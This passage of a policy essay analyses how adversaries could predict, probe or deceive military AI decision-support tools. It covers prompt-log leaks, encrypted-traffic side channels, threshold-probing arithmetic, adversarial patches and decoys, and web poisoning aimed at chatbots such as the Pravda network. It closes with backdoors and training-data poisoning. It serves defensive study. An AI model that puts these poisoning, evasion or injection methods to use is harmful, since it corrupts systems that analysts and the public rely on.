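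It is also unclear whether a model's leaning carries over when the supplier releases a new version. Payne sees close parallels between his results and an earlier study of about 32,000 decisions in a simpler game, in which an older Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models were cooperative. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, while its successor chose far fewer civilian targets than Llama did in Drinkall's simulations. These two tests measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. An adversary would have to repeat its tests on each new version, and could have to do so often if the Pentagon meets its goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

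### What unmodified models can say about real systems

Researchers ran most of these tests on off-the-shelf models with no military configuration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) argues that these conditions don't sufficiently resemble responsible real-world use. It reports a counter-study of its own, in which telling a model to "be cautious" or "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced escalation. It predicts that systems built for the military will do much better.

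This is a strong objection to treating a nuclear strike in a game as a forecast of what the Pentagon's software would recommend. Drinkall explicitly does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use will behave. The tests are still relevant, because the military versions start from models like these. Drinkall lists American defence programmes that use Claude on a classified cloud and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 to generate courses of action. Testing the public model shows the tendency that customisation has to change, but not whether customisation succeeds in changing it.

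The objection is also mainly about danger, and a less dangerous system can be easier to predict. If a short instruction changes the system's leaning, an adversary that doesn't know about the instruction will make worse forecasts. But "be cautious" is one of the first instructions an outsider would guess. If the system reliably followed it, opponents could count on its restraint, as they did with GPT-5.2 in the games without a deadline. The system's owner would also need to know whether the instruction still works under a deadline.

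None of these studies measured how well a public model forecasts the advice of a customised government system, and neither did the research on errors that public models share. The studies also didn't have officials read a model's advice and then make a decision. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the experts and the models played separately, and Wolfe's attachés played against the AI.

An adversary might try to fill this gap by having a model play the officials as well, but the results so far give it little reason for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues described some of their simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, and this made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated discussions also had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that can change a real decision. Newer models may be better at playing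 a particular person, but an adversary would need to test this against the decisions of real officials, and the CIA's virtual presidents need the same kind of test.

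## Learning from prompts, logs, network traffic and people

An adversary can learn a lot about a decision without running any model. In the border case, the analyst's question, the documents she attaches, when she asks and the tool she uses are all informative. If the ministry's traffic to its AI supplier triples at three in the morning, the state that moved the brigades can guess that somebody has noticed them, even if it can't read the messages. If it could read the question, it would know what the neighbour was worried about. An attached document might itself be secret, and the name of the tool would show which public model to study.

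### The cognitive fingerprint

Johnson, the Army strategist, argues that officers' prompts, taken together, form a "cognitive fingerprint" of how they reason. In his example, a student at a military college asks a chatbot for 500 words on how China would respond to a joint exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. An observer would learn little from that question alone, but could begin to see from the follow-up questions how the student thinks the problem through. Johnson compares this to stealing signs in American football, where a team that steals many calls can learn how its opponent likes to play as well as individual plays.

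He approves of Gemini for Government, the first chatbot on GenAI.mil, because it gives officers an alternative to commercial sites. But it also leads them to write many more prompts and gathers these in one place, and he thinks this collection could become one of the most valuable intelligence targets of the age. GenAI.mil has since grown. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of users at more than 1.7 million and cites research finding that people often tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person or a questionnaire.

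A thief would need the text of the prompts and some way to tie them to an office and a date. If each of the 1.7 million users had 100 exchanges a year, at three kilobytes each, the year's log would take up about 510 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If one exchange in 10,000 concerned a possible war, the log would contain 17,000 of them. Only the number of users is real; the other inputs are assumptions. A random one per cent of the log would contain only about 170 exchanges about a possible war, scattered across the armed forces. The complete logs of a single planning staff would probably be more useful to a thief than that sample. The danger of a central store therefore depends heavily on whether a thief can search it by unit.

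Prompts are also an unreliable guide to what people believe. A student may be typing in a lecturer's question. CIA analysts ask AI for arguments against the views they lean towards, so a foreign intelligence service that took those requests as the analysts' own opinions would get their views backwards.

Johnson acknowledges that adversaries have long studied American doctrine and exercises, but he says prompts are different because they expose what leaders worry about most. This is plausible. Doctrine describes how a force means to fight in general, and an exercise shows what it has practised, often for an audience, but neither reveals what a headquarters is worried about this week. Prompts would therefore add mainly timeliness and candour. Johnson doesn't compare what a reader could infer from prompts with what the same reader could infer from doctrine, so how much prompts would add is unknown.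 A war college could make that comparison using unclassified coursework.

Stolen logs could also help an adversary improve a surrogate model, a use Johnson doesn't discuss. Without them, the adversary has to guess the real prompt, and small changes in wording can change the advice. A log could contain the real question, the attached documents and the system's answer. With a few hundred logs, the adversary could measure how often its surrogate agrees with the real system and adjust the surrogate. This might be more useful for forecasting decisions than any fingerprint.

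### How the information could get out

The table ranks six channels by how well public evidence supports them. An isolated network here means one with no connection to the internet.

| Channel | Strongest public evidence | Does an isolated network close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements, contracts and job advertisements | The published documents themselves | No |
| Officials using public chatbots | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement exposed plans to OpenAI | Mostly, for secret files |
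| Breaches of suppliers | Breaches of a consultancy's chatbot and of an archive of officials' messages | Only against attacks from the internet |
| Insiders and suppliers' staff | Leaks and espionage that did not involve AI logs | No |
| Size and timing of encrypted traffic | Laboratory experiments | Mostly |
| Text that a model has memorised | For officials' prompts, argument alone | Mostly |

**Announcements** rank first because anyone can check them, although they reveal the least about how officials think. For example, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, approved for sensitive but unclassified information.

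A foreign service can collect all this lawfully and use it to narrow its list of possible surrogates to a handful of suppliers' models. Procurement notices can add some detail, such as how much labelling NGA planned to buy. Job advertisements might name the software a unit uses to store and search its files, though this is inferred from how employers usually write them, not from a documented leak. Agencies could publish less, but they would then also tell legislators and journalists less.

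### Officials and public chatbots

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to him about it after Politico broke the story. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the upload set off security alerts and a departmental review. CISA said he had a temporary exception to its ChatGPT ban and last used the tool in mid-July, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. These accounts show that the documents reached an American company but give no evidence that a foreign service saw them.

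A Chinese case shows how much a chatbot company can learn from its users' prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help with a six-part plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

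Other reports from this user described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics and the use of Chinese AI models. OpenAI's investigators could check some of these claims but couldn't confirm others. They found a hashtag from the Takaichi report on several websites, with hardly any views, and traces of a 2023 campaign that had falsely announced a dissident's death. Ben Nimmo, the lead investigator, said the activity "revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence operations", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a second group of accounts, which asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that showed how the group tried to avoid detection.

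This is the best public evidence that prompts can expose a state's plans, but it supports a simpler worry than Johnson's. One careless person pasted in the reports, so OpenAI didn't have to piece together a way of thinking from millions of fragments. OpenAI also had the text on its own servers. A foreign intelligence service would first have to break into the company or the account, unless the official had chosen a chatbot based in that service's own country. The Chinese user made that mistake, from Beijing's point of view, by using an American company's chatbot.

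An isolated network stops staff from pasting secret files into a public chatbot, but an officer can still go home and ask one about the same problem in general terms. Staff may also struggle to tell an official tool from a fake one. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that when GenAI.mil first appeared on government computers, people in the office wondered whether an adversary had put it there.

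### Breaches of suppliers and contractors

The closest parallel to Johnson's central store is Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, set an AI agent to look for ways into Lilli. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that the agent found 22 access points that required no login, and a flaw in one of them that exposed the whole database. The agent could then read 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text, on subjects such as strategy, mergers and client work. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that this took two hours and $20 of computing.

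McKinsey fixed the flaw, but accounts of the damage differ. The Stack refers to 728,000 private files, while OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), a short AI-generated summary, mentions only the names of that many files and says that no client data was compromised. That claim is hard to reconcile with the exposure of chats about clients' business, unless it means that nobody misused them. The agent could also write to the database, so a hostile intruder could have altered the data.

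In the Lilli case, a security firm broke into a company's tool and reported what it had done. In 2025, a hacker stole data from TeleMessage, a US government supplier that archived officials' chat messages so that agencies could comply with record-keeping rules. The stolen data were chat messages, not AI prompts. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the data, including diplomats, at least one White House employee and members of the Secret Service, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The messages covered about a day, and many were fragments. Reuters found nothing clearly sensitive in a limited review, though some chats concerned senior officials' travel, according to Ynetnews' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data*.

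Fragments from 60 people over one day revealed little, while the Chinese user's full reports revealed a whole programme. For an adversary deciding what to steal, a continuous record from one person seems more useful than fragments from many, although two cases can't establish a rule.

An isolated network would have kept out CodeWall's agent, which came in over the internet, but isolation does not protect copies that a contractor keeps elsewhere. If an intruder gets in another way, how much they can steal depends on how long the system keeps its logs.

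### Insiders

People with access can carry information out of an isolated network. Much of what outsiders know about the NSA's speech software comes from classified documents that Edward Snowden took from the agency. Foreign intelligence services also recruit company employees. OpenAI cites a 2023 case in which the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company.

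Neither case involved AI logs. But a supplier's engineer who maintains a ministry's system may know its exact model version, its standing instructions and the tests it failed, all of which an outsider with a surrogate model has to guess. The engineer could pass on most of this from memory.

### Inference from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but not its length or timing. Many chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model produces them. The usual encryption methods add a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so if a piece is a single word, "exercise" is still two characters longer than "attack" after encryption. Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of a chatbot's answers and infer the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

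In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the size and timing of encrypted answers from 28 commercial models revealed the topic of a conversation. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the topic from these patterns. The software scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the models, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 and 100 means finding every question on the topic without a false alarm.

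A spy is usually looking for a rare topic, which is harder to detect. McDonald and Bar Or projected that with one target conversation among 10,000 others, an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the targets on 17 models with no false alarms. They rightly advise reading this conservatively. Even if none of their 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900, by the usual 95 per cent limit. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20 per cent of the targets would get about 13 false alarms for each target caught. Eavesdropping would work much better on a line used only by a crisis staff. If one question in twenty there concerned the border, about 98 per cent of the same software's alarms would be correct.

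OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but some other suppliers declined to do so. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece. In a test on a model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Microsoft nevertheless judges in its blog post on the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that the remaining risk is no longer practical. That may be right for rare topics on a busy public service, but it is less reassuring for the crisis staff's line. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

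Other researchers got further despite such defences. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot and found full defences in only one. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records which conversations produce which traffic. An AI model then writes text that would fit the victim's traffic and refines it step by step. In medical and legal applications, this recovered an average of about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. An outsider can't become a customer of a ministry's private tool, so the first step would fail there.

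Network traffic can also reveal which model is in use. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten small models was answering. With 20 candidates, accuracy was 92 per cent. They could also distinguish between two models built on the same base, one of which had further training in science. The type of request was harder to identify. Using only the traffic from the answers, they chose correctly among six types 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

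Knowing which model is in use would greatly help an adversary choose a surrogate. But Pouryousef and colleagues had sample traffic from every candidate model, and no outsider has that for a secretly fine-tuned one. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists further drawbacks of traffic analysis, including the need to tap the line and to train separately for each supplier, and the result is still only a probability.

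Traffic on an isolated network never crosses the public internet. If the network joins distant buildings, someone could still tap the line between them, though the AI's traffic might be mixed with everything else the buildings send. Padding each piece of traffic doesn't hide a sudden rise in the total at three in the morning. To hide that, the network would have to send dummy traffic throughout every night.

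### Text that a model has memorised

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that appeared many times. Johnson writes that research has shown they also repeat users' private inputs, but he doesn't name a study. He also gives the example of Samsung, which banned tools like ChatGPT in 2023 after its engineers pasted secret source code into it. That incident exposed the code to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the model later repeated the code to anyone else.

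An officer's question could reach an adversary this way only if the supplier trained a later model on customers' prompts and that model memorised the question. The adversary would then have to extract it and recognise that an officer wrote it. A model is unlikely to memorise a question typed once, but more likely to memorise a standard briefing that hundreds of officers paste into the same chatbot.

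Fine-tuning on government documents makes the problem more serious, because the secret text is then certain to be in the training data. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Pentagon officials have warned of a related risk, that a model could inadvertently combine unclassified pieces of its training data into classified output. An isolated network prevents outsiders from questioning such a model, but anyone who stole the weights could search them for memorised passages at leisure.

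## Testing a system from outside by provoking its reactions

An adversary without a copy of the model, a stolen log or a tapped line can still probe the system by staging events for it to observe. In the border case, the other state drives sixty lorries towards the frontier one night and watches whether its neighbour sends up reconnaissance aircraft, cancels soldiers' weekend leave or increases its radio traffic. A month later it sends ninety. If the neighbour ignored sixty lorries and reacted to ninety, its threshold for an alert probably lies in between.

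Attackers can also probe software that guards computer networks. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, a 2019 National Academies workshop report, the computer scientist Wenke Lee explains that an attacker can send test packets, small units of network traffic, and note which ones the detection model lets through. The attacker can then work out what the model accepts as normal and disguise an attack to resemble it. An attacker can send packets at almost no cost and soon learns whether they got through. Testing a neighbour's reaction with a column of lorries is harder, because it takes fuel and drivers, and the neighbour may notice and discuss the column without doing anything an outsider can see.

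### Flights along the Soviet border

A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and a listener can use its signal to locate it and study how it works. Crews can hide a radar by leaving it off, but an aircraft heading towards their border gives them a reason to switch it on. During the Cold War, according to The Space Review, American aircraft regularly flew along the edge of the Soviet Union with specialists known as "ravens", who recorded Soviet electronic signals, mainly from radars. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, needed to know where the radars were and what they could do.

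The US Navy's Privateer patrol bombers flew "ferret" missions, most of which aimed to provoke Soviet fighters into intercepting them and to record the air defences' radio chatter, according to Hush-Kit's *10 Times the Soviets Shot Down US Warplanes in the Cold War* (2025). On 8 April 1950, Soviet fighters shot down a Privateer over the Baltic Sea, killing all ten crew members.

In the early 1980s, American bombers flew over the North Pole towards the Soviet Union and turned away just before reaching its airspace. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, these flights came at irregular intervals and were meant to keep the Soviets off guard and to test their reactions. These purposes conflict somewhat, because an opponent that is off guard may not react as it normally would.

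Time's article from the period, *Nikita & the RB-47*, describes each side's air defences as an "invisible frontier" whose strengths were always shifting. Anything learned on one flight could therefore go out of date. Even so, the radar flights were an easy form of probing because the signal came straight from the equipment the Americans were studying, whereas a decision-support system gives off no such signal.

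### The false alarms before October 1973

Repeated events can also change the reaction they provoke. From 1968, Egypt held large exercises near the Suez Canal every spring and autumn. In the spring of 1973, reports that Egypt was about to attack led Israel to raise its alert level and call up some reservists, at great expense. Israeli military intelligence had called war unlikely, and when no attack came, its standing rose. It is still unclear whether Egypt meant to attack that spring, but Egypt had seen that its preparations could alarm Israel and that it would have to hide the next ones better.

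That autumn Egypt moved troops and bridging equipment to the canal under cover of the annual exercise. It called up reservists in late September and made a show of sending many of them home two days before the attack. Israel had planned on at least 24 hours' warning, but its intelligence service gave only about ten.

American analysts made the same mistake. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years, and the manoeuvres looked like earlier drills, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). In one assessment, American analysts noted that this exercise might be somewhat larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but concluded that it didn't look like preparation for an offensive. Egyptian troops crossed the canal a few hours later, New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported.

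The Egyptian case is weaker evidence for deliberate probing than the radar flights, because Egypt learned much of what it knew about Israeli assumptions from newspaper interviews with Israeli leaders. But the case shows that an observer can learn to ignore repeated events. Warning software with a learned baseline, such as NGA's ASPEN, could also stop flagging them, so each probe may move the threshold that the adversary is trying to find.

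### Finding one threshold among 64

Suppose the adversary can send forces of 64 sizes, numbered 1 to 64. The neighbour's system raises an alert when a force reaches a certain size, and the adversary wants to know that size.

If the visible reaction always follows the rule, six probes are enough. The adversary starts with size 32. An alert means the threshold is 32 or lower, and no alert means it is 33 or higher, so 32 possibilities remain either way. Each further probe halves that number, to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the threshold is 37, the adversary sends sizes 32 (no alert), 48 (alert), 40 (alert), 36 (no alert), 38 (alert) and 37 (alert).

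Information theory uses bits to measure how much someone learns from a system's reactions. One bit is what they learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one of 64 equally likely thresholds takes six bits, because 2⁶ = 64. Each reliable reaction supplies one bit.

Now suppose the visible reaction matches the rule only 80 per cent of the time, because an officer sometimes overrules the software or the neighbour raises its alert level for an unrelated reason. The same six probes would find the right threshold only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶), since a single misleading reaction sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining range.

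Each probe is therefore worth less than a full bit. The amount lost is the entropy of the 20 per cent error rate, which measures how uncertain the adversary is about whether a given reaction was misleading:

H(0.2) = −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2) − (0.8 × log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits.

A probe yields at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, so the adversary needs about 6 ÷ 0.28, or roughly 22 probes. The same calculation for other match rates shows how quickly the number grows:

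| Reaction matches the rule | Most a probe can yield | Probes needed, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 6 |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 9 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 22 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 51 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 207 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

These figures assume the most efficient search possible, and simpler methods take more probes. For example, at a match rate of 80 per cent, an adversary could repeat each of the six steps nine times and accept the majority result. This would take 54 probes and still give the wrong threshold about 11 per cent of the time.

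The calculation also assumes that misleading reactions are equally common at every force size and unrelated to each other. But officers are more likely to disagree with the software about borderline forces, and the search ends up testing those. The rule may also depend on more than size. If there were eight possible kinds of supporting activity, such as field hospitals or fuel depots, and each had its own unrelated size threshold, the adversary would need about 170 probes to learn them all.

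Other sources of information can shorten the search. If a surrogate model or a stolen document narrowed the 64 sizes to eight, only three bits would be left to find, and about 11 probes could be enough. The adversary may not need the exact threshold. To send three brigades safely, it only has to know that three is below the threshold.

### What AI changes

The match rate depends partly on how often people follow the software. In the earlier example, the duty officer did so either 70 or 95 per cent of the time. If nothing else obscured the reaction, the adversary would need at least 51 probes at 70 per cent but only nine at 95 per cent. Automation bias therefore makes a system easier to probe as well as to forecast. Software also tends to apply the same standard at all hours, whereas officers on different shifts may apply different ones.

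Fast reactions also help the adversary identify what caused them. If the neighbour reacts three days after the lorries arrive, it may be responding to something else that happened in the meantime, but a reaction within ten minutes has fewer possible explanations. If several headquarters or allies use the same software, an adversary could spread its probes across them so that no single one sees many. This works only if the software has similar instructions and data in each place.

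However, findings can go out of date. An adversary that stages one probe a month needs almost two years to complete 22, and the neighbour may replace its model several times in that period. Some updates would leave the threshold unchanged, though. If the ministry's standing instructions call for an alert at four brigades, the next model will probably follow the same instruction.

Human discretion can also hide what the software concluded. In early 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program to help estimate world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, compares this conclusion to a long-range forecast and says the Soviet leadership responded as if to a hurricane. That May, Soviet leaders told KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.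 An outsider who saw only the intelligence alert that followed might have guessed that the program had predicted an attack.

An officer's discretion protects the defender only if it is hard to predict. If the officer always dismisses alerts about fewer than two brigades, the adversary's probes will reveal the threshold that the officer and the software apply together. That is more useful to know than the software's threshold alone.

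Brian Drake, the first director of AI at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, thinks that foreign services are probably preparing operations against American intelligence AI. In *Protecting American Investments in AI*, published by War on the Rocks, he suggests that they may wait to attack a system until its users trust it completely. A service that waited that long would have time for 22 probes. But Drake doesn't describe any state staging events to test another state's decision-support AI, and neither do Lee, Fischer or the other accounts of probing above. The reasons to expect such tests are older practice and arithmetic like the example's.

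### What a probe costs, and how a defender might notice one

In the search for the threshold of 37, four of the six probes set off an alert. A more cautious adversary could start with the smallest force and increase it one size at a time. If the reactions were reliable, this would set off only one alert but take 37 probes. The faster search is therefore more provocative, and it begins with a force half the maximum size.

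A state may mistake a large probe for the start of an attack. In late 1983, Soviet nuclear forces went on "combat alert" during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, according to an account from a member of those forces published by the National Security Archive (2018). The Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. NATO was not testing Soviet reactions, but a probe on that scale would carry the same risk.

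Provocation can also change the opponent's behaviour for years. Fischer suggests that American air and naval operations near the Soviet Union may have contributed to Moscow's decision in 1981 to have its intelligence services watch for signs of a nuclear attack. Anything the Americans had learned earlier about Soviet reactions might no longer have applied.

A defender that suspects probing can compare the sizes of recent forces with its own threshold. The last three probes in the example were 36, 38 and 37. If all 64 sizes were equally common in ordinary exercises, three forces in a row would fall within two sizes of the threshold only about once in 2,100 times. Real exercises are less random because armies move in standard units, so a cluster around the size of a brigade may not be a sign of probing. An adversary could also hide its tests among genuine exercises, though this would slow its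 search.

The adversary also has to watch the reaction. If its reconnaissance flights and listening ships turn up whenever a small column drives to the border and back, those drives are probably tests. The defender can spot this pattern more easily if its software records every event, the alert level that followed and the foreign sensors nearby. The defender would need to protect this record, since an adversary who stole it would no longer need to probe.

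The best evidence of a probe may come from the adversary's own messages. The Soviet Union could read American naval communications, largely through the spy John Walker, and Fischer reports that American forces used concealment and deception to offset this. A defender with that kind of access might learn that a column was only a test and could then avoid reacting visibly. Without that access, holding back is risky because the next column could be the start of an attack.

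## Using knowledge of a system to mislead it

If the adversary in the border case needs four brigades for its plan, it can't stay below the neighbour's alert threshold. It has to make the neighbour's system either undercount the brigades or describe them as routine. Anything the adversary knows about the system helps it choose between the two.

In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate the methods partly by when the attacker acts. In evasion, the attacker alters what a trained system observes. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data a model learns from. A backdoor attack involves both steps. The attacker first teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger, such as a word or pattern, and later puts that trigger in the model's input. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while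 answering. An adversary can try any of these without breaking into the ministry's network.

### Disguise and decoys

Armies were hiding vehicles under nets and setting out dummy tanks long before software analysed photographs. Computer vision adds a new weakness, because a model may rely on details that people ignore. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a driver would still have read the signs correctly. They have also printed spectacle frames that made face recognition mistake the wearer for somebody else. In principle, a pattern painted on a lorry could similarly stop software from counting it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on speech software. It changes a recording so slightly that it sounds almost the same, but the software transcribes it as whatever text the attacker has chosen.

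An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which small change to an image will most affect the model's output. With black-box access, where the attacker can only submit images and see the results, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a change that works. A foreign state facing a secret satellite system has neither kind of access, so it would have to design its pattern on a substitute model and hope that it fools the real one. The pattern would also have to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the satellite took the picture.

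This may be why real attackers usually use simple methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American benefit offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A separate study examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and hadn't used any of the mathematical methods from the research literature. An army would probably also start with simple methods, such as using camouflage nets and bad weather for concealment.

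A decoy exploits software that is working as designed. If an adversary places rubber tanks forty kilometres from a real brigade, the model correctly recognises their shape and reports a brigade in the wrong place. The duty officer sees the same map symbol for a rubber tank as for a steel one. If the report is one of the products that NGA sends out without human involvement, perhaps no one has looked at the image.

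Developers can train a model on disguised examples with the correct labels, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Many other defences have failed. In one study, researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and in another, researchers defeated 13 various defences. A different type of sensor may be a better check. For example, a heat sensor could show that a rubber tank has no warm engine, unless someone has fitted a heater.

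### False pages for open-source tools

The CIA's Osiris summarises public and commercially available material. To influence such a tool, an adversary needs the tool's search to find pages the adversary has planted, but may not need to know which model the tool uses. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation*, which describes research he co-wrote for the think tank Demos, points out that planting such pages works immediately on the live web, without changing the model.

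The most studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Because the network published so much and appeared to have so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that its intended audience was chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group calls this practice "LLM grooming".

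That intent is an inference, but the evidence about another Russian operation is more direct. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions, include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The plan also called for editing at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The Ukrainian site Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* described the documents, citing Bloomberg. The documents show what the contractor proposed, which may be more than it delivered.

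Researchers disagree about how well this works. The company NewsGuard warned about it in a March 2025 audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) challenged the audit with its own test. In 2026, Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet. The newest audit is the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

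| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network, ten chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, described by Carl Miller | Claims from one sanctioned outlet, five models | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | 70% and 71% |

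The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, used obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, only 34 of 416 answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a false claim. Nearly all 34 came from questions about narrow details that no reputable outlet had covered. They call such gaps in coverage "data voids" and conclude that these explain the citations better than deliberate grooming does. Their evidence is also thin, because it comes from 13 questions asked on a single day.

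For a defender, the two explanations overlap, because an adversary can create a data void by inventing an event. Reputable outlets don't report on something that didn't happen. GDI asked models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. In one answer, Mistral Large said yes. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI put the question to Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to presenting the capture as settled fact.

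Ordinary users seldom ask about a single village, so the low figure of 5 per cent from Alyukov and colleagues may be a fair guide to the public's risk. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots with 30 questions on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods and found that they did "surprisingly well" overall. But military analysts routinely ask about single villages, so their risk is probably higher than 5 per cent. It is probably still below GDI's 70 per cent, because GDI deliberately picked topics with no good coverage and analysts also have satellite imagery.

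The wording of an answer affects whether an analyst thinks to check it. Mistral repeated a claim in 71 per cent of its answers and presented it as true in 48 per cent of those. For Claude, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. About a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's therefore gave the analyst no reason to doubt the claim. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of answers in the Demos test used the outlet's claims without mentioning their source.

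The language of a question can also affect the answer. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave accurate or partly accurate answers to every question in English and Ukrainian, but supported Russian propaganda in 29 per cent of its answers in Russian. This is only weak evidence, because the audit asked seven questions per language and 29 per cent is two answers.

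The obvious defence is to give the search a list of sites to skip. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to settle the matter, as GDI says, but one possible reason is that the same claims also appear elsewhere. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* adds that the network keeps opening new sites, so any list soon goes out of date.

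### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Removing something a model has already learned is much harder than dropping a bad website from its search, which a ministry can do in an afternoon. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive that copies about two billion web pages a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even compared with a single month's pages, that is only about one in 50,000.

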